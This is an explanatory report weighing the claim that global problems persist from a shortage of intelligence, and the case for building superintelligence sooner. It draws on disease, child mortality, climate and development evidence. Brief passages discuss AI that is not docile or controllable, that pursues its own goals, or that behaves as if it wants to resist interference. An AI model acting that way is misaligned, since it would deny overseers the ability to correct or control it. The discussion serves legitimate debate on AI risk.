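# Are the world's main problems due to too little intelligence? The case for faster superintelligence and the case against it

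## The claim and the argument built on it

Some technologists and scholars make what this report calls the scarcity claim, that disease, poverty, war and climate change persist mainly because the world has too little intelligence to deal with them. Some of them conclude that if engineers can build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that far outdo the best human minds, they should do so soon, to supply the intelligence the world lacks. Critics answer that many problems have other causes, or that such a system could kill or disempower everyone. The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, since intelligence can be scarce even if a very intelligent machine would be dangerous.

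### The claim in its proponents' words

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, made a brief version of the claim in *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post of short remarks on the news. He called himself "mildly in favor" of superintelligences arriving sooner rather than later, because "superstupidity has already been given its chance and been found wanting." If the choice was between a machine that wrecks the galaxy to make paperclips and a deluded autocrat who burns civilisation to the ground while his supporters cheer, he was just about ready to risk the machine. The paperclip machine is a stock thought experiment about great ability in the service of a worthless goal.

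The remark is half a joke, and "superstupidity" is a broad term. In the same post, Aaronson lists authoritarianism, climate change, ocean acidification and nuclear war among the most urgent challenges, and none of those looks like a simple shortage of clever people. He was more explicit a few months later in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, where he pictures the earth gone desolate because people could not coordinate. He compares the situation to a prison whose inmates could escape if they all believed in the plan and worked together. Each inmate sees that the others do not believe in it, and sensibly gives up. The inmates aren't stupid, so even Aaronson seems to attribute a good part of the trouble to something other than weak problem-solving.

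By March 2023 Aaronson was spending a year working on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he estimates about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it plays a central role in saving humanity. He favours proceeding "with extreme caution", and concedes that estimates like these may rest on other made-up numbers. His case for going ahead depends on his pessimism about everything else, because even before AI he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century (human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) far above 2%. A small chance of rescue is worth much less to someone who thinks civilisation is fairly safe without AI.

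Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, makes a calmer case from prices. In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, a letter to his readers from around the start of 2024, he wants to bring the debate back to one question: "Are we better off with more, or less, intelligence in the world?" He argues that a skilled doctor or a patient tutor is expensive to hire because feeding, raising and training a knowledgeable person costs a great deal, and that AI could make that kind of help cheap for everyone. This is scarcity in the economist's sense, a good thing that most people cannot afford enough of. The argument is most convincing for services that the rich already buy. On climate change, Ng says only that intelligence has "a significant role to play". He adds that more intelligence "isn't the only thing", because societies also have to share the wealth, deal with the effects on jobs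 and prevent evil uses.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) hedges much less in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He writes that AI could be "a way to make everything we care about better" and that developing it is a moral obligation. His psychological evidence is that smarter people do better on average in school, work, health, income, leadership, parenting and a dozen other areas. He also argues from history that people used intelligence to get from mud huts to modern medicine and energy, and raised their standard of living about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years.

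Neither point supports as much as Andreessen claims. Some of what a smart person gains, such as a job or a seat at a good university, comes at someone else's expense, and that part of the gain would disappear if everyone became smarter together. The 10,000-fold rise is too high a figure, because a ten-thousandth of a present-day American income is under ten dollars a year, and nobody could have survived on that. The true gain is still enormous. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, whose notes on Andreessen's essay are otherwise scathing, accepts this and adds that most of the rise came in the past hundred years. He objects that Andreessen counts only the successes and ignores the weapons that physics and chemistry produced.

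The three overlap surprisingly little. Ng and Andreessen mostly want a great deal of cheap, useful AI, with people in charge of it; Andreessen insists that people will own and control it like any other technology. Neither text depends on a machine that surpasses humanity. Aaronson does discuss superintelligence, but he wants it soon because the present course frightens him, and he does not explain how the machine would put things right. The full argument, from scarce intelligence to early superintelligence, is therefore reconstructed from parts that different people supply.

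### Two early versions, and two changes of mind

Older writers came closer to stating the whole argument. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, began his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good did not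 explain how anyone would ensure that the machine was docile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, wrote *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, as a teenager. In it he argued that no problem is hard in itself, only hard for a given level of intelligence, so a modest increase in intelligence would make some impossible problems obvious and a large increase would make all of them obvious. This is close to the purest form of the scarcity claim. He also calculated how quickly progress could accelerate. He assumed that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The next doubling takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the one after takes a year, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which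 point the model yields infinite speed. No physical process does that, and the sum depends on research speeding up exactly in step with the hardware, with no experiment or factory holding it back. Yudkowsky argued for urgency because about 150,000 people were dying every day, and he thought none of those deaths was necessary.

Both men changed their minds about the conclusion. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good came to suspect late in life that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival". Yudkowsky described his reversal in autobiographical essays in 2008. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so nobody had to design its goals, and he came to think this was a mistake. By 2012 Aaronson's blog archive, *The Fate of Humanity*, was introducing Yudkowsky as the man with the paperclip example,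 who worked on how to build a "friendly AI" that would use its intelligence for human welfare. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

Yudkowsky kept the first half of his old argument when he changed his mind. He still thinks intelligence is about the most powerful thing there is, and he did not decide that the world had plenty of it. His belief in its power is a large part of why he is afraid.

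### What intelligence is, and what it is not

Ng's letter defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions, but "good" is ambiguous. If it means good for the world, then every harmful decision shows a lack of intelligence, and the scarcity claim is true by definition. A dictator who starves a province to stay in power would count as unintelligent even if the plan worked.

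A narrower definition keeps the claim open to evidence: intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situation. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, turned this idea into a formula in 2007. Write π for the agent and μ for an environment, meaning any situation that a computer program could simulate. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all such environments,

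where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments weigh most, but an agent has to do well in very many of them to score highly. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. It is useful mainly for what it leaves out. The rewards come with the environment, so a high score shows that an agent is good at getting what counts as success there. It tells an observer nothing about what the agent would pursue if left to itself, or whether that would be any good for other people.

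Several things that people confuse with intelligence are then separate from it, as measles vaccination illustrates. John Enders and his colleagues needed intelligence to develop the first measles vaccine, which came into use in 1963. The nurse who gives the injection today needs knowledge of a procedure that somebody else worked out. Vaccination also takes resources, such as refrigerators, roads and salaries. A minister who spends the vaccine budget on a palace may be very intelligent but lacks good will. Another minister may care about children but spend the whole budget on a prestigious hospital while rural clinics close. That minister lacks wisdom, the judgement of which goals are worth the effort. And if each family skips the injection because it counts on the neighbours' children being immune, the families lack the ability to act together.

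Enders also shows how strong the case for scarcity can be. He is one of six medical researchers and public-health workers whom the psychologist Steven Pinker credits with saving more than 100 million lives each. Aaronson repeats the list, somewhat astonished that he had heard of none of them. If six people did that much, a few more like them might have done more. The figures somewhat overstate what each individual did, because other researchers would probably have made some of the same discoveries a few years later, and the discoveries saved lives only where somebody delivered them.

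Pinker's book opens with a maxim from the physicist David Deutsch that anything the laws of nature allow is achievable given the right knowledge. Even if that is true, a lack of intelligence may not be what prevents us from getting the knowledge. Some knowledge comes only from watching what happens. For example, a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes about ten years, however intelligent its designers are.

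Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Pinker doubts that the idea makes sense, because he sees the brain as a bundle of special-purpose modules and "general" intelligence as barely coherent. In an exchange on Aaronson's blog, he asked who would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good baby-sitter. Aaronson had already argued in his 2018 review that some general problem-solving ability plainly exists, whether one number measures it or several, since Newton had more of it than a fool, and a fool has more than a chicken. Newton's brain also had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food his ancestors could find, so it is hard to believe that he was near any physical limit on intelligence.

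Aaronson has the stronger argument, at least about the definition. A system that beat the best humans at nearly every cognitive task would be superintelligent even if it did so with a thousand unrelated modules. The definition leaves open whether such a system could cure diseases or end wars.

### The premises

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The world's main problems persist because intelligence is short.
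2. Superintelligence would supply what is missing.
3. The new intelligence would go to work on those problems.
4. The dangers of superintelligence cost less than waiting for it.

So superintelligence should come sooner.

Getting from premise 1 to premise 2 takes a further step, which is easy to miss. "Intelligence is short" could mean that the world needs ten million more competent doctors, teachers and engineers, and Ng's cheap AI might provide roughly that without ever surpassing an expert. A problem might also need both intelligence and several other things, in which case more intelligence alone would not solve it.

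Premise 3 is about who directs the AI. Andreessen assumes people will, and he pictures an AI tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist and an adviser for every leader. In Yudkowsky's early essays, the machine directs itself towards whatever is truly right. Evidence against one of these assumptions may not count against the other.

Premise 4 compares how much danger a given delay would remove with how many people would suffer or die in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a formal model of timing around this trade-off. The premise is easy to misread, because it can hold even if superintelligence is dangerous, provided the danger would be just as great after a thirty-year delay. Nor is a small danger enough to establish the premise, since a short delay might remove most of that danger with little added suffering or death.

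### Where the opponents object

Critics of the argument usually attack its later steps rather than premise 1. A typical example is a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned that creating AI might be the last event in human history, but also said that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. A few critics do reject premise 1, among them the technology writer Navneet Alang, who denies that solving the big problems requires more intelligence. Opponents rarely claim that today's problems come from too much intelligence. One could argue that a duller humanity would have no nuclear weapons or surveillance states and might be more likely to last the century, but people mostly say this to provoke.

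Pinker disputes premise 2, arguing that the physical world would hold back even a brilliant machine. To carry out a plan to improve itself, the machine would still need a new chip factory, raw materials and human cooperation. A plan to get rid of malaria would presumably face similar constraints.

Jacobs's notes contain a sharp objection to premise 3. Andreessen predicts that AI advisers will make wars less deadly, because commanders now make terrible decisions under pressure and with poor information. Jacobs answers that states at war often kill a lot of people because they want to, not because they lack information, and that good advice would help them do it. Yudkowsky's later worry is also an objection to premise 3, but it concerns the machine's goals rather than its users' goals. A machine with goals of its own may not work on the problems people built it to solve.

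Jacobs also points out a tension in Andreessen's argument. Andreessen says the AI tutor has infinite compassion and something like infinite love, but when he discusses danger, he says AI is only code, with no more wants than a toaster. He could resolve this by saying that the tutor merely behaves compassionately. But then a machine might also behave as if it wants to resist interference, just as a chess program plays to win without being alive, and the people affected would not much care whether the want was real.

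Premise 4 draws the most criticism. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) treats the arrival of AI systems that match or exceed people across many cognitive domains as a critical juncture at which humanity has to decide how far to go. Someone can hold this view and still accept everything in Ng's letter about doctors and tutors.

A small example shows how premise 1 can be true and the conclusion false. An epidemic kills ten people a month in a town of 1,000, and all the town lacks is a drug. A chemist makes one that will cure everybody, unless the recipe has a fault, in which case it will kill everybody. The chance of a fault is 5%, and a month of tests would find and fix it. If the whole town takes the drug today, the expected number of deaths is 5% of 1,000, or 50. If it waits for the tests, ten people die and the rest recover. Taking the drug sooner is a mistake, even though the shortage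 is real, the drug is the right remedy and the town means to use it well. If the tests take six months instead, 60 people die during the wait, and taking the drug at once is better, at least for someone who thinks that a 5% chance of losing the entire town is no worse than 50 separate deaths.

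## Which of the world's problems come from not knowing what to do

Premise 1 of the argument was that the world's main problems persist because there is too little intelligence. One way to check it is to ask three questions about each problem. Does anyone know a remedy that works? Can somebody pay for it? Do the people with the power to apply it want to?

Only a "no" to the question about the remedy clearly points to a shortage of intelligence. The answers help identify what economists call the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits a result. Adding more of the other inputs helps little. For example, a village with a full pharmacy but no nurse would gain almost nothing from a second pharmacy.

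The word "plainly" matters, because a clever enough remedy can overcome a shortage of money. Until the late 1960s, a patient badly dehydrated by cholera needed a drip, with sterile fluid and someone trained to insert it. Researchers then found that the gut absorbs salt and water much better when sugar is added. In 1971 Dilip Mahalanabis, a doctor treating refugees from the war in Bangladesh, was running out of drips, so he handed out a drink of sugar, salt and water. The death rate in the camp fell from around 30% to under 4%. Before that discovery, someone sorting problems with the three questions would have attributed cholera to a lack of money and overlooked how much a new treatment could help.

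### Diseases without a good remedy

The scarcity claim is strongest for Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia. About 57.4 million people had dementia in 2019, and *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease* gives a projection of 152.8 million for 2050. Many people want a cure, including rich and powerful people who expect to grow old, and drug companies have spent billions looking for one. The same paper cites a count of mid- and late-stage trials registered from 2004 onward, in which 98 compounds failed and two succeeded. That success rate of 2.0% compares with an average of 17.8% across medicine. Even the two successes are doubtful, since Biogen stopped selling one of them, aducanumab, in 2024, and only China ever approved the other.

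Two newer drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, do somewhat better. Both are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In the main trial of lecanemab (Christopher van Dyck and colleagues, 2023), patients on the drug got worse by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points for patients on a placebo. In *Welcome to CTAD25 in San Diego!*, an address to a conference on Alzheimer's trials, Paul Aisen (2026) describes both drugs as the first to change the course of the disease itself. His reasons include that the gap between drug and placebo widens with time and that the benefit persists after patients stop treatment. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* judges the drugs much more harshly, saying that they modestly slow decline for a limited period in carefully selected patients in the early stages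 of the disease, and neither stop nor reverse it.

A 2026 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 17 trials of seven such antibodies and concluded that the whole class offers little meaningful benefit. Many Alzheimer's researchers objected that 15 of the trials had tested drugs that failed or that their makers withdrew, so the average is a poor guide to how well the best two work (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The objection is fair, but even if Aisen is right about everything, nobody can yet stop the disease.

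The kind of shortage is less obvious here. The journalist Sharon Begley reported in 2019 that Alzheimer's researchers with rival theories had struggled for years to get grants and publish papers because many influential people in the field were committed to amyloid. If so, the field already had some of the ideas it needed but was bad at funding and publishing work on them. Testing those ideas also takes patients and years of observation.

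Ageing is a clearer case of not knowing what to do. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues fed the drug rapamycin to old mice. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% for females and 9% for males. No trial has shown that any drug does the same for people. But a lack of money also holds back research. Nir Barzilai, who studies ageing, and several colleagues want to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. Its patent expired long ago, so no company stands to make much from the answer, and the researchers spent about a decade trying to raise the tens of millions of dollars the trial would cost. A superintelligent system might well have better ideas than metformin, but somebody would still need to fund the tests.

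### Children who die of things doctors can treat

Most deaths of young children are different. Jones, Steketee and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, how many of these deaths known methods could prevent. They studied the 42 countries that accounted for 90% of the world's deaths under the age of five, and listed 23 measures that poor countries could realistically deliver to nearly everyone, including breastfeeding, mosquito nets and antibiotics for pneumonia. For each country and each cause of death, they calculated how many children would survive if coverage rose from its level at the time to 99% (90% for exclusive breastfeeding). They counted each child only once, even if more than one measure could have saved that child.

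Known methods could have prevented an estimated 6.0 million of the 9.7 million child deaths in those countries in 2000, or 63%. Counting only measures with strong evidence lowered the figure to 57%. The share varied widely by cause, from 91% of deaths from malaria and 88% of those from diarrhoea to only 39% of those from birth asphyxia, in which a baby gets too little oxygen during delivery.

The same paper reports low coverage. Mahalanabis's drink, by then thirty years old, reached about 20% of the children who needed it, although full coverage alone would have prevented 15% of all the deaths. Insecticide-treated nets and similar materials reached 2%. The public-health school LSHTM, in *Child deaths target could be achieved easily, but time is running out* (2003), put the cost of these measures at "just a few pence". That seems to be the price of a sachet of salts, and a child also needs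 a staffed clinic within reach. Most health systems don't achieve 99% coverage for anything. The 63% is best read as a measure of what the methods could do if everybody got them.

Child deaths have more than halved since then. An estimated 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, 2.3 million of them in their first month, according to *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), which presents estimates by the World Health Organization (WHO), other UN bodies and the World Bank. Among newborns, complications of premature birth caused 36% of deaths and complications of labour and delivery 21%. Among older infants and toddlers, malaria was the largest killer at 17%, followed by pneumonia and diarrhoea. WHO still considers most under-five deaths preventable with proven, low-cost methods. But the death rate has fallen by only 1.5% a year since 2015, compared with 3.9% a year between 2000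 and 2015, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), which summarises the same UN report.

UNICEF's projections allow a rough check on the old Lancet figure of 63%. On current trends, another 27.3 million children will die before 2030. If every country had the average death rates of high-income countries, 9.9 million would die. The difference is 64% of the total, surprisingly close to the Lancet figure given that the two calculations have almost nothing in common. This suggests that somebody already knows how to prevent about two thirds of these deaths, though not necessarily cheaply, since children in rich countries also have clean water, well-fed mothers and intensive-care wards.

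Knowing how to save children's lives does not ensure that anyone will pay to do it, or wants to. Countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict have a quarter of the world's births and half of its deaths under five. In 2025 the Gates Foundation projected that child deaths would rise that year for the first time this century, from 4.6 million to 4.8 million (Fortune, 2025). These figures come from a different model from the UN's and are not comparable with it. Devex (2025), a news service on foreign aid, pointed to the steep cuts in global health funding in the same year. The rise is a projection rather than a count, and the timing alone does not prove that the cuts are to blame. But lost knowledge would not explain it, since people still knew how to treat illnesses such as diarrhoea.

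Child mortality counts against the scarcity claim, though less than it first seems to. Jones and colleagues listed vaccines against rotavirus and pneumococcus, which cause much severe diarrhoea and pneumonia, as promising but not yet proven. Both later came into wide use. Among children past their first month, death rates have fallen since 2000 by 75% for diarrhoea and 63% for pneumonia, probably in part because of the new vaccines. The death rate from prematurity fell by only 32%. A very premature baby may need warmth, help with breathing and a trained nurse at any hour. Doctors know how to provide this care, but not how to provide it very cheaply, and finding a way would save a great many lives. Malaria also presents new problems as the parasites grow resistant to drugs and new kinds of mosquito spread.

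The world also lacks some basic data. Southern Asia has 25% of the world's deaths under five, but only 7% of the country-years of data behind the UN estimates come from there. Without good records, a health minister can't tell which districts' babies are dying, or of what. Collecting this information takes surveys and people to register births and deaths.

### Climate change

Climate change is hard to place because it is several problems. For electricity, researchers and manufacturers have largely done their part. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, a kilowatt-hour from a new large solar plant cost about 42 US cents on average in 2010 and about 4 cents in 2024, roughly 40% less than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative. Intelligence explains a good deal of this fall. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found in 2018 that research and development accounted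 for most of the fall in the cost of solar panels up to 2012, though bigger factories became more important after 2001.

Yet solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Output had doubled in three years, but that is still slow compared with the size of the problem. The Global Carbon Project, a network of climate scientists, expected carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to reach a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

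The reasons for the lag are mostly mundane. In the United States, the typical power plant completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Sunlight is free, so nearly all the cost of a solar plant comes at the start, and whether the plant is affordable then depends on the interest rate. The International Renewable Energy Agency assumes that capital for such projects costs about 3.8% a year in Europe and 12% in Africa. Coal mine owners resist the shift to clean energy, and people who don't want pylons near their homes oppose new power lines. Each country also pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, which gives even a well-informed government a reason to wait for others to act.

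We still lack good ways to cut emissions from steel, cement and long flights. In 2023 the International Energy Agency estimated that about 35% of the emission cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market, down from nearly half in its 2021 estimate. Ng's modest remark that intelligence has a significant role to play looks about right. Better batteries and cheap clean steel would help a great deal. They would also make the politics easier, because a government takes less political risk when it adopts something that saves money.

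### Whether poor countries' governments know better

The World Bank estimated that 808 million people were living on less than $3 a day in 2025. Governments know how to relieve this hardship by giving people money. How a whole country becomes rich is much less settled, and economists disagree about whether ignorance is a major reason that countries stay poor.

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the political scientist James Robinson make the best-known case against blaming poverty on ignorance. The "ignorance hypothesis", as they call it, is that poor countries stay poor because neither their rulers nor the experts know which policies would make them rich. They think most economists believe it. If it were true, good advice would help these countries a lot, and a superintelligent adviser would presumably give very good advice.

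Acemoğlu and Robinson's main counterexample is Ghana. After independence in 1957, Kwame Nkrumah's government planned a shoe factory in the middle of the country. The hides would travel more than 500 miles from the north to a tannery in the south, the leather about 200 miles back north to the factory, and the shoes 200 miles south again to their main market. The government also built a mango cannery in an area that grew no mangoes, with a capacity greater than world demand. Nkrumah had competent economists around him, including Tony Killick, who recorded these details, and Arthur Lewis, who later won a Nobel prize. They conclude that Nkrumah knew the projects were inefficient and wanted them anyway because they won him political support.

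Kofi Busia, Ghana's prime minister in 1971, is better evidence. He kept the currency overvalued and food prices low, which pleased people in the cities at the expense of farmers. When foreign exchange ran short, he agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to devalue, on 27 December 1971. Riots followed in the capital, and within weeks the army overthrew him and reversed the devaluation. Busia had understood the economics but avoided the sensible policy because he thought it might bring him down.

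Acemoğlu and Robinson conclude from cases like these that rulers get policy wrong "not by mistake or ignorance but on purpose." Acemoğlu told MIT News that most consequential "policy mistakes" are by design, because leaders aim to keep power or enrich themselves. He and Robinson explain China's growth in the same way. On their account, China brought in markets because Deng Xiaoping's faction defeated its rivals in the Communist Party, not because its leaders belatedly discovered that collective farming gives people poor incentives.

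The cases show that competent advice was available in Ghana, but they don't quite show that Nkrumah believed it. Many respected economists of the time recommended state-led industry, so a president could find expert support for very different policies. As a review in The American Interest (2012) notes, the book contains no regressions or game theory, unlike the academic work behind it, so readers have to trust its choice of examples. Devpolicy, a blog on development policy, objects that institutions that share power widely are important but are only part of the explanation, and that Acemoğlu and Robinson are too quick to dismiss other factors, such as disease. The Chinese case is also less one-sided than they suggest. Once Deng's allies were in charge, they let some provinces try family farming before extending it to the whole country, which suggests they weren't sure it would work.

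Acemoğlu and Robinson also argue that if ignorance were the problem, well-meaning leaders would quickly learn which policies work. But they may learn slowly. *Learning the Wealth of Nations* (Buera, Monge‐Naranjo and Primiceri, 2011) models policymakers who judge free markets by what has happened in their own country and its neighbours. Droughts, wars and swings in the price of copper also affect a country's economy, so a leader could draw the wrong lesson for decades without being corrupt or stupid. Fitted to data from many countries, the model matched a large fraction of policy choices since the Second World War, including how slowly governments adopted free-market policies. It also predicted that a new shock as large as the Great Depression would push governments back towards state control.

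A good fit doesn't show that governments were learning, because neighbours also share lenders, patrons and threats. If a dozen governments opened their markets around 1990, they may have studied one another's results, or they may have lost Soviet support and needed a loan from the IMF. Both accounts are probably partly right. The public record could look much the same for a ruler who wants growth but doesn't know how to get it as for one who knows how but doesn't want it enough.

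### Test scores and growth

Some evidence, however, suggests a shortage of trained minds. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared the economic growth of 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with their pupils' scores in international maths and science tests. They found that a country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher (100 points on the PISA scale) grew about two percentage points a year faster. Over forty years, that would make it more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. Once they took test scores into account, years of schooling made almost no further difference to growth.

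Such a correlation could arise in several ways without skills causing growth. Fast-growing countries can afford better schools, and an honest government may produce both good schools and a good economy. Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate shrank by about a third when they allowed for open trade and secure property rights. To better isolate the cause, they looked at immigrants in the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in their country of origin earned more if that country had high scores, but the home country's scores made no such difference for people from the same countries who had gone to American schools. This is decent evidence that good schools raise a person's earnings, but weaker evidence about whole countries, since part of what one worker gains may be a job that somebody else would have had.

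In 2017 Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye objected that many of the tests took place near the end of the growth they were supposed to explain, or after it. When they compared scores with growth in the years that followed, the relation was much weaker. The sample also includes few countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where extreme poverty is now concentrated.

Even if Hanushek and Woessmann are broadly right, their scores measure what millions of ordinary pupils have learned. That isn't the same as intelligence, let alone the same as a government having one brilliant machine to advise it. Ng's cheap AI tutors would suit a shortage of learning better than a superintelligence would. Some governments have also run bad schools for generations, which Acemoğlu and Robinson would explain by their political institutions.

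### Deutsch and Alang

Deutsch, whose maxim about knowledge opens Pinker's book, could accept every fact about Ghana and still blame ignorance. His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* states that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge, and he makes no exception for evils that people inflict on purpose. When the science writer John Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether world peace was possible, Deutsch said yes. In his view, war comes from a lack of knowledge, as all evils do, and only the laws of physics can permanently keep people from creating the knowledge they need.

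*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by an admirer with some doubts, raises the complaint that Deutsch seems to be saying only that we could solve any problem if we knew how. It replies that Deutsch denies that any worthwhile knowledge is out of our reach. That claim has content, because a philosopher who thinks the human mind can never understand consciousness has to reject it.

Deutsch's principle runs into trouble when a problem involves opponents. Deutsch could say that Busia didn't know how to devalue without provoking a coup, and that may be true. A slower devaluation, with subsidised food for the capital in the meantime, might have prevented it. But if knowing how to persuade, buy off or overrule opponents counts as knowledge, it is hard to see what failure could count against the principle. Even a dictator deliberately starving a province would count as a lack of knowledge,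 because the people there did not know how to stop him. Deutsch told Horgan that he worried most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. In the ordinary sense of the word, such people already know too much, so to fit them under his principle he has to count their bad morals as a lack of knowledge too.

*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a critical blog post, makes the charge of untestability at length. It quotes Hall's reply that scientific explanations should be open to refutation, but that it is a mistake to demand this of moral or philosophical claims. That is reasonable up to a point, but Premise 1 is used to justify a practical decision. Someone who wants to risk extinction to get more intelligence has to show that more intelligence, rather than more money or better rulers, would make the difference,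 and a principle compatible with every possible history cannot show that.

The principle works better as advice about where to look. Deutsch thinks geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, should come before cuts in emissions. Whatever its dangers, it is attractive partly because it might need fewer people to agree than cutting emissions would, much as the rehydration drink needed fewer nurses. There is often a cleverer way around an obstacle that looks political, but we shouldn't assume there always is.

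Deutsch's view also supports the case for superintelligence less than one might expect. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and limited only by memory and speed, which we can increase. On this view, the world lacks knowledge, but producing it doesn't require a higher kind of mind.

Alang takes nearly the opposite position in *AI Is a False God*, a 2024 essay for the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*, where he treats the big problems as mainly political. This fits the missing mosquito nets and the fall of Busia very well, but it does not fit Alzheimer's disease, because no change of government would give doctors a cure. Alang and Deutsch each apply one explanation to every problem, and the cases are too varied for that.

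The table below roughly sorts the problems. The entries are judgements, and several problems appear twice because their parts belong in different categories.

| Problem | Does anyone know a remedy? | Can somebody pay for it? | Do those with power want to apply it? | What is mainly short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | No; two drugs slow it modestly | Companies have spent billions on research | Yes | Knowledge |
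| Ageing | No; nothing proven in people | Hard for drugs without a patent | Mixed | Knowledge, and money for trials |
| Child deaths from diarrhoea, pneumonia and malaria | Mostly yes | Yes, with aid | Often not enough | Money, staff and political will |
| Deaths of premature babies | Largely, in well-equipped hospitals | Not in the poorest countries | Often not enough | Money and trained staff, or a cheaper method |
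| Emissions from electricity | Mostly yes | Yes, where loans are cheap | Divided | Grids, cheap finance and political will |
| Emissions from steel, cement and flying | Only in part | At a high price | Divided | Knowledge and political will |
| Hardship in extreme poverty | Yes, giving people money | Yes, if richer countries help | Not enough | Political will |
| Slow growth in poor countries | Disputed | Varies | Often not, according to Acemoğlu and Robinson | Disputed: rulers' incentives, knowledge of policy or skills |

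## How much extra intelligence would achieve

Premise 2, that superintelligence would supply what is missing, is most plausible for problems where the main shortage is knowledge. Even there, how much a superintelligence would add depends on the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much one more unit of intelligence improves a result when everything else stays the same. A very capable machine could transform a field within months if the return is high, but its excellent ideas might pile up untested if the return is low.

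Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the phrase into the debate with his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His list of obstacles comes from someone who expects enormous benefits from AI, though by September 2026 he was also calling for slower development. He compares intelligence to pilots in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces. An air force needs both pilots and planes, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help much.

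Amodei names five things that can limit what extra intelligence achieves. One is the speed of the physical world, since cells grow and mice age at their own pace. Another is data, since particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three stars pulling on one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days. The fourth is the constraints people impose through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is the laws of physics, which intelligence cannot change.

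Amodei thinks that intelligence would gradually find ways around many of these obstacles. He predicts that "powerful AI" could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines millions of copies running at once, each working much faster than a person. So even on his optimistic forecast, increasing brainpower far more than a thousandfold would speed up biology only about tenfold.

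### An example with two inputs

A small model shows how that can happen. Suppose progress depends equally on intelligence, I, and on everything else, E, which covers laboratories, patients, money and time. Both start at 1. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5, the inputs replace each other poorly, and output is their harmonic mean:

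Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/E).

Raising I to 1,000 gives an output of 2 / (0.001 + 1), or just under 2, so a thousandfold rise in intelligence only about doubles output. If the elasticity is 1, output is the square root of I × E, and the same rise multiplies it by about 32. The table shows how output changes for different increases in intelligence while everything else stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Intelligence × 2 | Intelligence × 10 | Intelligence × 1,000 |
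|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 266 |

The first column of results shows why the matter is hard to settle with present-day evidence. When intelligence doubles, the three cases are almost indistinguishable, and a study of real workplaces could easily fail to tell 1.33 from 1.46. The differences become huge only for increases that nobody has yet observed.

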